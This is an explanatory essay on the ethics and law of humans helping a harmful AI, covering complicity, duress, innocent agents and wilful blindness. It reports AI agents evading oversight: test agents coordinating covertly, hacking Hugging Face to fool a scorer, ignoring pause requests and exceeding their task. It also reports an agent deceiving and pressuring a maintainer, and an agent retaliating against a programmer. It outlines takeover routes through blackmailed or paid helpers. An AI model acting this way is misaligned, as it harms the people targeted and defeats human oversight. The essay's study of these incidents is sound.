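# The ethics of helping a harmful AI under threat, deception or conviction

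## Who helps a harmful AI, and what has to be judged

The ethics of helping a harmful AI is the study of how to judge people whose acts advance an artificial intelligence system's harmful aim. Such a person is a *helper*, whatever they knew or wanted. Helpers include a bank clerk who approves a payment without seeing that an AI has disguised it, an employee who hands over a password under threat, a landlord who is paid well to rent the AI a room full of computers, and someone who helps because they believe AI systems should run the world. Few people would blame these four equally, and much of the subject is about why. It draws on long-standing work in philosophy on complicity, coercion and responsibility, on how criminal courts have treated accomplices and people who acted under threat, and on historians' continuing debates about those who worked with occupying armies.

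Most work with AI raises no such question. If a firm has an AI agent keep its accounts, that is normally *cooperation*, which means working with an AI toward ends that one has set or accepted. An agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. *Collaboration* means knowingly helping to carry out an AI system's harmful plan, whether willingly or under pressure. The term is used here in the darker sense it took on in occupied Europe during the Second World War. A person can move from cooperation to collaboration without doing anything different. Suppose a clerk uploads invoices for the agent in March, learns in April that the invoices are false, and is still uploading them in May. By May the clerk is collaborating, because the clerk now knows that the work serves a harmful plan.

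A larger possibility than these single cases is a *machine faction*, which would be a set of AI systems acting together for ends that conflict with human interests, along with the people who serve them. One AI with one dupe is not a faction, and neither is a criminal gang that uses AI as a tool, because the people in the gang set its ends. Nobody has yet found a machine faction, but in July 2026 a large group of AI agents acted in a way that had several features of one.

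### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where researchers share AI models and data. The agents that broke into it belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skill with ExploitGym. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The test makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some of those with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in the folder names of a shared software store.

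Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents were on the message board. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

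METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had read the published paper on the test and inferred that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version ran no such check, so the attack was unnecessary. The agents also had little need to steal answers, because within hours of the first message they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 97 wrote in their reasoning that they wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. AI tools did this sorting and the investigators had little time to check it, so the general finding is more reliable than the exact counts.

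The agents certainly acted together, whether or not they amounted to a faction. A few coordinators handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for what they called the "collective", and others pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. Many noted that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

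However, the agents did not always cooperate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some that blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and a few that refused to take part because they judged the hacking unethical. The others were working together only to pass a test. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and activity dropped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

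The episode therefore does not show a lasting faction, but agents evidently banded together repeatedly. OpenAI dates the first improvised message to 12 May. Its engineers wiped one message board in early July, before the attack, and new agents built another within days. After the attack, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that other OpenAI agents had used a nearly dormant programming wiki as a message board for about two months. When the moderators began deleting pages, one agent posted directions to a backup. No known group kept its members and had a purpose beyond its tests. The evidence on that point is limited because OpenAI restricted the outside review to events up to 13 July, which several critics told Nolan or said publicly was too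 narrow.

No people knowingly joined the agents to form a faction. Agents applied for access to private datasets and in a few cases got it. One applied through a stolen account that it chose because the account looked well established and so more likely to be approved. If a person approved any of these requests, that person was a helper only in the weakest sense, and unknowingly. Another agent proposed writing to a dataset's owner, but a different one vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means tricking people to get past security.

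### Why an AI would look for human helpers

Writers on AI takeover have expected for years that some humans would help. They reason that AI systems run on machines that belong to someone else, and that if a great many of these systems were obviously working against humanity, people could attack or switch off the few sites that hold most of the servers. AI systems planning a takeover would therefore want property of their own, safe from shutdown, and an easy way to get it is through a person who can sign a lease. The site would belong to a human on paper, so the authorities would find it hard to detect.

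The same writers list several ways an AI could win such a person over. It could manipulate, deceive, blackmail or otherwise threaten people. It could also make them an honest offer, telling them that AI systems will probably end up in charge and that those who help now will fare better. It might give helpers inventions, or instructions for making a lot of money, and they could use the proceeds to rent more servers. It could threaten people in key positions, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run large numbers of AI systems. Some people would help without ever finding out, for example by manufacturing robots that contained a hidden means of control.

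This shows that helpers would be useful to an AI, but not that it would need them. The writers who make this argument also describe routes that require no one's help, such as breaking into a company's servers and faking a record of honest work. The July agents took a route of this kind, breaking into machines, and on the one occasion they are known to have discussed writing to a stranger, they decided against it.

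The closest real case of an AI trying to turn someone into its helper came later the same month, in a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. If the maintainer had approved the code, they would have contributed to an attack while believing it to be routine work. AISI warns against reading too much into the case because it had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, found unsanctioned acts in only 10 of 122 runs, and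 could not tell how far the agent believed the people it was writing to were part of an exercise.

### The contractor

The hard questions of blame arise when a person keeps helping for months. None of these incidents involved someone who did, but an invented case can.

In month 1 an AI agent hires a contractor to open accounts for what looks like a lawful business. In month 2 the contractor learns that the business is a fraud and wants to stop. The agent threatens to publish the contractor's private messages if the work stops, and the contractor carries on. (The threat is plausible. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* describes an agent that researched a volunteer programmer after he turned down its work, then published an attack on his character.) By month 4 the threat has lapsed, and the contractor stays for the pay. By month 6 the contractor is recruiting other people and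 telling them that the AI should be in charge. If other AI systems are working with the agent, the contractor now belongs to a machine faction.

The contractor is deceived in month 1, blackmailed in month 2 and a paid accomplice in month 4. An outside observer would see little difference between these stages, because the contractor opens accounts and the fraud's victims lose money throughout. A single verdict on the contractor would be too harsh for one stage or too lenient for another, so each stage has to be judged separately.

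### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

Judging even one stage means asking both whether the act was wrong and whether the person is to blame for it. People often treat these as one question. Opening accounts for a fraud helps to rob people, and in that sense the contractor did something wrong in month 1. But the contractor isn't to blame, because they had no reason to suspect the fraud. Some philosophers hold that whether an act is wrong depends on what the person had reason to believe, so they would say the contractor did nothing wrong. They agree that the contractor isn't to blame. A person can also deserve criticism when the act itself harms nobody, as when someone tries to defraud people but mistakenly opens accounts for a genuine charity.

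A person who wants to escape blame for a harmful act can offer a justification or an excuse. A *justification* is a reason why the act was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. For example, a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard has a justification. An *excuse* concedes that the act was wrong but gives a reason why the person is not to blame, or is less to blame. A driver who runs a red light because someone secretly drugged their drink has an excuse, even though running the light was wrong.

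Whether an act was justified or merely excused affects what other people may do. If it was justified, others in the same position may do the same, and outsiders generally should not stop them. If it was excused, others should avoid it where they can, bystanders may step in to prevent it, and the people it harmed can still complain of being wronged. Excuses also come in degrees more readily than justifications do. For example, a bad fright may remove only half the blame for an act.

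In month 2 the contractor could try either plea. "Going on was the lesser evil" is a justification, and testing it means comparing the harm of exposure with the losses of the people the fraud robs. "It was wrong, but I was terrified" is an excuse, and it depends on how frightening the threat was and how much resistance one can fairly ask of a person. The answer matters to the next person an AI blackmails. If the contractor was justified, that person may give in too, but if the contractor was only excused, the next person should be advised to hold out, even though people will understand if the person gives in.

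### The questions in order

An assessor may be a judge, an employer, or a friend trying to be fair. The questions below build on one another, so it makes sense to take them in order. There is little point in weighing the pressure on someone who contributed nothing, or in asking whether someone shared an aim they had never heard of.

1. *What did the person contribute, and to whose wrong?* Complicity means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, in a way that can make the contributor answerable for it. That someone else is the principal, the one who commits the main wrong. Whether an AI can be a principal is a puzzle in itself.
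2. *What did the person know?* In month 1 the contractor resembles what lawyers call an innocent agent, a person whom another uses to commit a crime and who lacks the guilty mind that the crime requires. Harder cases concern people who could have found out, and people whose beliefs the AI itself has worked on.
3. *What pressure was the person under?* Coercion means controlling what a person does by force or threats. To tell a threat from an offer one needs a baseline, the situation against which to compare the proposal. Publishing private messages looks like a plain threat, but the prospect of losing well-paid work is less easy to place.
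4. *Did the pressure justify giving in, or only excuse it?* Duress is the usual name for the plea that a person did wrong because of a serious threat.
5. *Did the person endorse the aim?* Endorsement means accepting the AI's aim as one's own, so that one would serve it without threat or payment. By month 6 the contractor seems to do so, although a frightened person may say the same things to stay safe.
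6. *How much blame results?* The earlier answers have to yield a judgement of degree, and for the contractor it will differ from month to month.
7. *Who else is responsible?* Companies built the AI and put it to work, other people may have ignored warnings, and the machine itself did much of the harm. If none of them can fairly answer for some part of it, there is a responsibility gap, and the helper who happens to be within reach may end up carrying more than a fair share.

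## What the helper contributed, and to whose wrong

By month 4 the contractor knows that the business is a fraud, faces no threat, and is still opening accounts for it. Most people would call the contractor an accomplice, but an accomplice normally answers for a wrong because someone else committed it. A person who lends a burglar a crowbar shares the guilt of the burglary because the burglar is guilty. Here a machine planned the fraud, and if machines cannot do wrong, it has no guilt for the contractor to share.

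Lawyers call an accomplice's liability derivative. *Complicity* (Bazargan-Forward, 2017) explains that in English and American law, complicity is a way of becoming liable for someone else's crime, not a separate crime. Courts may punish an accomplice as they would the person who committed the crime. Derivative liability differs from vicarious liability, under which an employer or parent who did nothing wrong must answer for an employee or child. An accomplice has done wrong by helping on purpose. However, the help makes the accomplice liable for fraud only if there was a fraud, and a fraud seems to need someone who committed it.

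There are three ways to resolve the puzzle. One can hold that the AI is a wrongdoer after all, that the real wrongdoers are the people behind it, or that the contractor is directly responsible for the victims' losses even if no one else is guilty.

### Whether the AI is a wrongdoer

The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI systems with companies and states. An agent, in his sense, has states that work as beliefs about the world and states that work as goals, and it can act on its goals in light of its beliefs. Economists cannot explain what a company does without treating it as an agent, and he thinks this is a good provisional reason to believe it is one. The same reasoning applies to many AI systems.

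Responsibility takes more than agency, since a dog is an agent too. List adds three conditions. The agent must be able to judge right from wrong and respond to that judgement, it must have the information it needs to judge its options (or reasonable access to it), and it must have control over which option it takes. He argues that a well-run company can meet these conditions. For example, it may have an ethics committee, and people can put moral objections to it and get a reasoned answer. He sees nothing in electronic hardware that would stop an AI from meeting the conditions too, although he thought in 2021 that existing systems did not.

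Since then, a few OpenAI agents have refused on ethical grounds to join the Hugging Face attack, which is some evidence that such agents have the capacity for moral judgement. The agents that knowingly went beyond their task are not evidence against it, because an agent can have that capacity and ignore it, as a thief does who knows that stealing is wrong. But a model's written reasons do not always produce its behaviour, and nobody has shown that they did in this case.

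If an AI does meet the conditions, there is no puzzle, and the contractor is an ordinary accomplice to the AI's fraud. But the convenience of that result is no reason to assume that the AI meets them. As List points out, a hurricane that does enormous damage is not responsible for it merely because nobody else is.

### Whether the wrong belongs to people behind the AI

Somebody built the AI, and somebody usually runs it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes people's relationships with AI as "layered" because the company that provides the AI also shapes the exchange. On this view, the contractor was also dealing with the people behind the AI.

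When a criminal gang runs the AI, the gang is the principal, the AI is its tool, and the contractor is the gang's accomplice. This analysis works badly for an AI that has taken up a harmful aim nobody gave it. Suppose the developer skipped a safety test. The developer's wrong is carelessness, which was complete before the contractor opened any accounts, so the contractor contributed nothing to it. The contractor contributed to the fraud, which no one at the developer committed.

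There may also be no human wrongdoer. List holds that people are responsible for an AI's actions only if they played a relevant part, by knowingly and willingly operating the AI, authorising it (as an owner or regulator might), or designing it. People in all three roles may have taken proper care. He compares them to parents, who do a great deal to shape their child but are not normally responsible for what the child does as an adult.

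### Whether the helper answers directly

The most promising answer comes from two imaginary murders in Bazargan-Forward's paper. In the first, a person wants an innocent enemy dead and asks a friend to do the killing. The person estimates a 60 per cent chance that the friend will do it, and the friend does. In the second, the person builds a killing machine that works 60 per cent of the time, and it works. Both times the person intended an innocent death and did something that had a 60 per cent chance of causing it, and the death followed. Bazargan-Forward concludes that the person is liable in both cases because they culpably caused a death. The friend is also guilty, but the instigator's guilt does not depend on the friend's.

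If this is right, the AI's innocence does not excuse the contractor. It is enough that the contractor culpably helped cause people to lose their money.

An older view denies that the two murders are alike. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish, following H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, held that nobody can strictly cause another person's free choice, only influence it, so the law needs a separate doctrine to hold accomplices liable. Bazargan-Forward replies that this would put human decisions outside the ordinary course of nature, which is hard to believe of anything that depends on a brain. The dispute hardly matters for an AI's helper, because Kadish's argument covers only free and voluntary choices. If an AI cannot choose in that sense, people can cause what it does just as they cause a car to move, and the helper is directly liable even on Kadish's view. If it can choose freely, it is much more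 plausible that it can do wrong, and the helper can be its accomplice.

A better objection is that some wrongs can only be committed in person. Someone who pays another person to lie, for example, has not lied. Bazargan-Forward accepts this as a point about words but thinks that bringing about a lie on purpose is morally much the same as telling one. He allows that the payer's act may be somewhat less wrong because it is less certain to result in a lie. He also allows that, with a wrong such as torture, the person who does it face to face shows a viciousness that we cannot safely attribute to someone who brings it about through others.

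In the murder cases, unlike the contractor's, the human has the plan and the machine carries it out. When the machine gives the orders, the helper may not want the harm at all. The contractor wants to be paid, so direct liability has to rest on what the contractor knew about the risk to the victims, not on any wish to hurt them. Bazargan-Forward gives a closer example, in which someone supplies a gun to an armed robber for a quarter of the loot. The supplier is liable for the robbery because they culpably did something that risked one. The same reasoning applies to someone who supplies an AI with a bank account.

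Taking orders also tends to move the helper closer to the harm. The person who asks a friend to kill is at the start of the chain, and many things could still prevent the death. A helper who follows an AI's instructions often takes the last step, such as signing the form or sending the transfer, when the loss is nearly certain. But a helper usually sees only part of the plan. The contractor answers directly for what the accounts made possible. If the same AI also breaks into a hospital's network without the contractor's help, the contractor did not cause the break-in and is answerable for it only if they are connected to it in some other way.

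### Help that makes no difference

The contractor's obvious defence is that the AI would have hired someone else. If so, the victims would have lost the same money, and it is unclear what the contractor contributed.

The legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that accomplices always make a difference to the world, and that they make it through principals. If I pay a hitman, I cause him to kill, but he is the killer. Help can count even when the principal did not need it. A burglar who uses my tools has had my help, even if he would have got in without them. What does not count is help that has no effect whatever on the principal. That is only a failed attempt to help, which may be wrong but is not complicity. (He took this to be English law too. The UK Supreme Court later said in *R v Jogee*, in 2016, that prosecutors need not prove that the help made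 a difference to the crime.)

Gardner considers the same defence from an arms dealer who says that if he did not sell the weapons, someone else would. The dealer may be right about the total number of weapons sold, but he must still justify his own sales. He can justify them by the sales he displaced only if displacing them was his reason for selling, which it never is. The contractor is in the same position. Someone who took the job to keep out a more ruthless recruit, and who opened accounts as slowly as possible, could at least appeal to what the alternative would have been, but someone who took it for the money cannot.

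Michael Moore, in *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, also puts causation at the centre but draws the more radical conclusion that the law hardly needs a separate category for accomplices who cause the harm. A principal normally commits a crime by causing something the law forbids. Many accomplices cause it too, so Moore holds them liable on the same footing. He recognises that other accomplices do not cause the harm, including some who only raise the chance of it.

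In *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2008) replies to Moore that causal contributions differ in kind. Moore thinks a contribution can be larger or smaller, but that the distinction between "direct" and "indirect" contributions is not a causal one. Gardner thinks it is, because each of us is responsible for our own actions in a way that we are not responsible for other people's, even when we contribute to them. A helper can sometimes be both a principal and an accomplice.

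Neither of them was writing about AI, but their disagreement affects whether the AI's moral standing matters to what the contractor did. If contributions differ only in size, it doesn't matter. If it also matters whether a contribution passes through another responsible agent, then the contractor is an accomplice when the AI is a responsible agent, but starts to look like the principal when it isn't. On this second view, a contractor who insists that the AI is only a machine makes their own position worse.

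Christopher Kutz rejects the idea that a contribution has to be causal. Collins and de Haan (2021), in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, set out his Complicity Principle: I answer for what others do when I intentionally take part in their wrong, and I answer for the whole of what we do together, "independently of the actual difference I make". I take part intentionally when I do my share of what I see as a joint project and the others see it in roughly the same way. Kutz does not hold me answerable for things that fall outside any plausible version of our shared goal, or for consequences that nobody in the group could reasonably have expected.

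### An AI with hundreds of helpers

Kutz's view is most attractive when many people each contribute very little. Bazargan-Forward's example is the Assassination Fund. A villain asks local criminals for money to have a politician killed, and hundreds of small donations arrive, far more than a hitman costs. The villain hires a hitman, who kills the politician. The murder would still have happened without any one of the donations, and some of the money may never have been spent. Yet it seems absurd to hold none of the donors responsible for the murder.

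An AI could easily create a case like this. Suppose one needs 200 bank accounts to move £3 million of stolen money. It expects some recruits to drop out, so it recruits 300 strangers online, and each opens one account knowing that the money is stolen. The AI sends £15,000 through each of 200 accounts and leaves the other 100 unused. (The coordinators of the Hugging Face attack already divided work on this scale, though only among other agents.) If any one of the 300 had refused, the AI would have used a spare account and the victims would have lost just as much.

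The 200 people whose accounts carried money are easier to deal with. Gardner thinks a good theory of causation will combine necessity with sufficiency. The 200 accounts together were enough to move the money, but 199 would not have been. So each account was a necessary part of a sufficient group, and in that sense each helped to cause the loss. Bazargan-Forward denies that any donation to the Assassination Fund passes a test of this sort. That seems hasty for the donations the villain spent, but fair for those left in the barrel.

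The 100 people with empty accounts are the hard case. On Gardner's view, they tried to help and failed, unless the spare accounts made the AI more willing to go ahead. On Kutz's view, any of them who meant to do their part is accountable for the full £3 million, just as the others are. But it is unclear how many had that intention. Some may have thought they were joining a scheme to move stolen money, while others may have thought only that they were renting out their names for a fee. It would be strange if the second group were less accountable because they took less interest in what the money was for.

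Bazargan-Forward instead argues that the villain acted on the donors' behalf. She in effect promised to hire a killer if enough money came in, and they accepted the promise by paying. If she had spent the money on something else, they could have complained that she broke her word. People answer for what someone does on their behalf, even if their own money stayed in the barrel. This relationship is stronger when the agreement is formal rather than tacit and when the stakes are higher, so a donor to a murder fund has a stronger tie to the villain than a householder has to a neighbour who agrees to tidy the garden.

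This solution works for donors, who authorised the villain to act for them, but not for most of an AI's helpers. The 300 strangers did not authorise the AI to do anything. They followed its instructions, and if anyone was acting on someone else's behalf, they were acting on the AI's. The solution does fit a helper who gives an AI money or computing power to pursue a shared aim. Even then, the AI must be able to make a promise that the helper could hold it to, which again depends on what sort of agent it is.

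Collins and de Haan offer the most useful way to handle the 300. They think Kutz makes people answer for too much. In one case, two siblings tell off a boy who has been bullying the youngest, and the eldest beats him up without their knowledge. All three meant to protect the youngest, and a beating is a foreseeable way to do that, so on Kutz's principle the two who only talked must answer for the beating too. In another case, one looter enters shops that others have already broken open, while a second runs ahead shouting that anyone can loot the street. Kutz holds both answerable for the same things, although the second drew other people in.

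Their own proposal is that a person answers for more of a group's harm the more closely its members are connected, meaning the more they share an intention, influence one another, and know what the others are doing. Members with no connection each answer only for their own portion, while those with the strongest possible connection each answer for all of the harm. Most cases lie in between, and members' portions overlap.

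The 300 strangers have almost no connection with one another. Each person whose account carried money is responsible for about £15,000 of the loss, and the other 100 are responsible for none of it. If the strangers find each other in a chat group, swap tips on getting past the banks' checks and win over people who have doubts, their shares grow and begin to overlap. The contractor in month 6, who is recruiting others, is also responsible for part of what the recruits do.

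An AI could exploit this by dividing the job among more helpers. With 30,000 helpers, each would answer for only £100, and people who would never accept responsibility for £3 million may accept it for £100. But Collins and de Haan separate what a person is to blame for from how much they are to blame for it. A helper who knew about the whole scheme and joined without hesitation may be highly blameworthy for a small portion. The same distinction applies to the people with the empty accounts. They were as willing as the rest, and we can criticise them for that without pretending that they took anybody's money.

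### Grades of involvement

Chiara Lepora, who worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity in *On complicity and compromise* (2017) as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that is causal or could have been. In their account, people who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal and bears full responsibility for it. Someone whose involvement has no effect, such as a person who pardons a wrong that is entirely in the past, is less than complicit. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their 2013 book, divides the contributions between these two cases according to whether the contributor is to blame.

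| Grade | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association only | Keeps company with the wrongdoer, or overlooks or forgives the wrong, with no effect on it | A flatmate who knows what the contractor is doing and whose silence changes nothing |
| Contribution without blame | Helps to bring the wrong about, but not voluntarily | A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint |
| Blameworthy contribution | Knowingly and voluntarily helps with someone else's plan | The contractor in month 4 |
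| Joint wrongdoing | Shares the plan and carries out part of it | The getaway driver in a gang of bank robbers |

A person can move up this scale without doing anything new. If the contractor keeps opening accounts partly because the flatmate can be relied on to keep quiet, the flatmate's silence has become a contribution.

Contributions also differ in weight. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin may be essential to the murder, meaning that it would not have happened without them in any similar situation. A back-up sniper who never fires is only potentially essential, because the murder would have needed their shot only if the first had missed. Lepora and Goodin count potential contributions as complicity, so they would treat the 100 people with empty accounts more severely than Gardner would. An AI that cannot walk into a bank may need a human, but it rarely needs a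 particular one, so most of its helpers will be at most potentially essential.

A contribution weighs more if it comes late in the chain of events, and it matters whether the helper can undo it. The contractor can close an account before any money arrives, but an employee who gives an AI a password cannot take it back. It also matters whether the person made the plan or took it from someone else, and whether they adopted it eagerly, accepted it or merely complied. The book combines these factors with what the person knew and how freely they acted in a formula for blame.

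In their book, Lepora and Goodin reserve "co-operation" for people who share a wrongful plan, which makes it one of the gravest forms of involvement. They use "collaboration" for going along with someone else's plan, which is less grave. These terms can mislead because the definitions given earlier reverse that order. Under those definitions, cooperation with an AI is usually harmless and collaboration is graver. Collaboration in that sense includes both the coerced bank teller, if an AI is behind the robbery, and the convert who has made the AI's plan their own. Lepora and Goodin would call the teller a collaborator and the convert a co-operator.

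The contractor's contribution reaches its highest grade in month 6, when they decide whom to recruit and what to tell them. Until then they were following the AI's plan, but now they are helping to make it. That makes them a joint wrongdoer with the AI, if an AI can be a wrongdoer at all. If it cannot, the contractor's only partners in guilt are other people, and the contractor may be the principal. The contractor need not have the same role in everything the AI does. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* treats a person who helps to plan a robbery and then backs out as a principal in the conspiracy but only a contributor to the robbery. Similarly, the contractor could be a principal in the recruiting but only a contributor to a break-in that the AI pays for with the proceeds.

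## Helpers who did not know the plan

An accomplice knows at least roughly what they are helping with, but the contractor in month 1 does not. A person who does one small job for a harmful AI may never find out what it was for. Such ignorance usually excuses people, but some deliberately avoided finding out and others didn't bother to ask, so an assessor has to establish why the person didn't know.

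### A crime made of lawful jobs

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal researcher Joshua Krook (2026) describes how an AI agent could break a crime into small tasks and hire people for them on ordinary freelancing sites. In one of his scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme, in which members profit by recruiting new members who pay to join, and most members lose their money when the recruits run out. The agent draws up a plan and a set of accounts, then hires people to register a company, arrange its financing and organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme has regular meetings and a fringe religion that the agent wrote to inspire followers. The user, who never intended a crime, is shocked to discover what has happened.

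An AI can hide a scheme from people with minor roles in it, but anyone who deals with the victims is likely to notice something. Registering a company or booking a hall is lawful, and someone who does only that has little chance of seeing what it is for. Whoever runs the scheme's weekly meetings, however, will hear speakers promise members money for bringing in their friends.

Human criminals have long hidden their plans from some of their accomplices. An AI agent can do this more easily because it can write hundreds of job advertisements in minutes, and the people who answer them never need to meet.

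### How much of this hiring happens

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is the best-known place for AI agents to hire people for physical tasks. The agent or its owner posts a task and picks an applicant, the worker sends proof such as a photograph, and the site then releases the payment. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, but that figure doesn't measure how many jobs workers have done.

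People still do most of the hiring. The site's founder says most listings come from humans who run or use agents, Jordi Pérez Colomé reported in *Hire a human* (2026). In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, Iman YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 listings collected on 31 May, nearly all from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled as coming from a human, 72 from an agent or bot, and 31 from "other". More than half had already been cancelled, and two rival sites were almost empty.

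An earlier count suggests a larger role for software. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, looked at 303 listings from the site's first two weeks and found that 99 had arrived through channels meant for programs. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which would be hard to do by hand. However, a person can also post through those channels. The labels do not help either, because 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including all 99 that came through software. Neither study therefore establishes how many of the employers were AI agents. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, and workers had filled fewer than 3 per cent of them.

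AI agents probably hire people, but on a small scale, and neither study reports an agent that assembled a crime this way. Some of the listings show how little a worker may learn about a job. One automated system posted seven jobs that involved phoning an organisation and sending the answers to a web address, where software collected them. Pérez Colomé found that someone in Porto earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The job was probably harmless, but the listing gave no reason for it, and the worker had no way of telling.

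### The innocent agent

The standard example of an innocent agent, someone who unknowingly helps commit a crime, is the wife in an old English murder case. In 1572 John Saunders wanted to kill his wife so that he could marry another woman. His friend Alexander Archer advised him to poison her and bought the arsenic, which Saunders gave her in a roasted apple. She ate a little and handed the rest to their three-year-old daughter. Saunders objected that apples were bad for small children, but he let the girl eat it because he was afraid of giving himself away. His wife recovered, but their daughter died. According to the contemporary report, reprinted in Penny Crofts's *The Poisoned Apple of Malice* (2013), Saunders was guilty of murder but his wife, "because ignorant, is not guilty".

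The much later case of *Cogan and Leak* tested how far the idea goes. Leak persuaded a drinking companion, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Cogan said he had believed she consented. A jury convicted both men, although Krook writes that Cogan was never charged. According to the case summary *Regina v Cogan and Another*, the Court of Appeal cleared Cogan in 1975 because his belief was real, even though it was unreasonable. It upheld Leak's conviction on the ground that he had used Cogan as a means to commit a crime.

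The court could clear Cogan only because the House of Lords had ruled a few weeks earlier that an honest belief in consent was a defence, however unreasonable. Parliament changed the law in 2003 to require that the belief be reasonable, so Cogan would probably be guilty today, even if he were just as ignorant.

According to 6KBW's barristers' guide *Secondary Parties Crime*, a person who uses an innocent agent commits the crime as a principal. In the Saunders case, responsibility therefore falls on Saunders rather than his wife. In Krook's pyramid scheme example, it would fall on an AI that the law cannot convict, and the user above the AI intended nothing wrong. Krook sees a responsibility gap here and proposes reforms to close it. These reforms concern how responsibility should be divided and don't affect the verdict on the person who booked the hall. Saunders's wife would have been just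 as innocent if a machine had given her the poisoned apple.

The law also has to decide how much a helper must know to be guilty. Krook cites *Johnson v Youden* (1950), in which the court held that an accomplice must know the "essential matters" that make up the crime. A builder had illegally charged a buyer £250 too much for a house. Two of his solicitors knew nothing about the extra payment and were not guilty. A third had learned of it and was guilty, even though he had persuaded himself that it was legal. In *R v Bainbridge* (1959), a man supplied cutting equipment that others used to break into a bank. The court held that he had to know what type of crime they intended, but not which bank or when. A vague idea that something illegal was going on would not have been enough.

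By this standard, the contractor becomes an accomplice once they learn that the business is a fraud, even if they don't know who the victims are. Someone who thinks only that "there's something odd about this job" is not yet an accomplice.

### Wilful blindness

If helpers can be convicted only when they knew about the plan, they have a reason not to find out. Courts have responded with the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which they treat a person as knowing a fact if the person suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it.

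In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a stranger in Mexico offered Jewell $100 to drive a car over the border. Jewell noticed a hidden compartment in the boot but didn't look inside. It held 110 pounds of marijuana. The court upheld his conviction for knowingly bringing in the drug because he had avoided certainty so that he could deny knowing. The US Supreme Court later held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the person must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. English courts similarly consider whether the person suspected the truth and didn't ask because they didn't want their suspicion confirmed.

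Wilful blindness requires suspicion, whereas a careless person never suspects anything, perhaps because they never think about it. Krook suggests that some hired helpers will suspect a crime and adopt a "don't ask questions" approach, and that courts could count this as a guilty mind. For some offences, prosecutors need to prove even less. Under British money-laundering law, they often need to show only that the person suspected the money came from crime, and courts have taken suspicion to mean thinking there is a real possibility that it did. A contractor who moves money through bank accounts may therefore be in legal danger well before they could be convicted of helping with the fraud itself.

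It is less clear whether wilful blindness is morally as bad as knowledge. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that the two are equally bad only when the person has seriously failed in a duty to find out. This seems right. Jewell could have opened the compartment in seconds, and he stood to gain from not doing so. Someone who puts off a check for fear of what their employer would do has also avoided the truth, but has a better reason.

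### When not knowing is itself a fault

Careless helpers are harder to judge because they had no suspicion to suppress. The philosophers Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), argue that we blame such people far too readily. Their argument has four steps.

1. If a person does wrong because they don't know some fact, they are to blame for the wrong only if they are to blame for not knowing.
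2. People can't simply decide what to believe. So they are to blame for not knowing only if it resulted from something earlier for which they are to blame, such as skipping a check.
3. Either they knew at the time that it was wrong to skip the check, or they didn't. If they didn't, they are to blame for skipping it only if they are to blame for that ignorance, and we are back at the first step.
4. The chain has to stop somewhere, and it can stop only at a point where the person did something they knew to be wrong.

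Holly Smith's paper *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who harms a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know that this is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read a recent medical journal. On Zimmerman and Rosen's view, he is to blame for the harm only if at some point he knew he ought to keep up with the journals and chose not to. If keeping up never struck him as important, he is blameless, unless that attitude resulted from something else he did knowing it was wrong.

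In later work, Rosen also concludes that we can hardly ever be confident that anyone is to blame. Someone who acts against their own better judgement, knowing that what they do is wrong, looks from the outside just like someone who has talked themselves into thinking it's fine. We can rarely tell which has happened.

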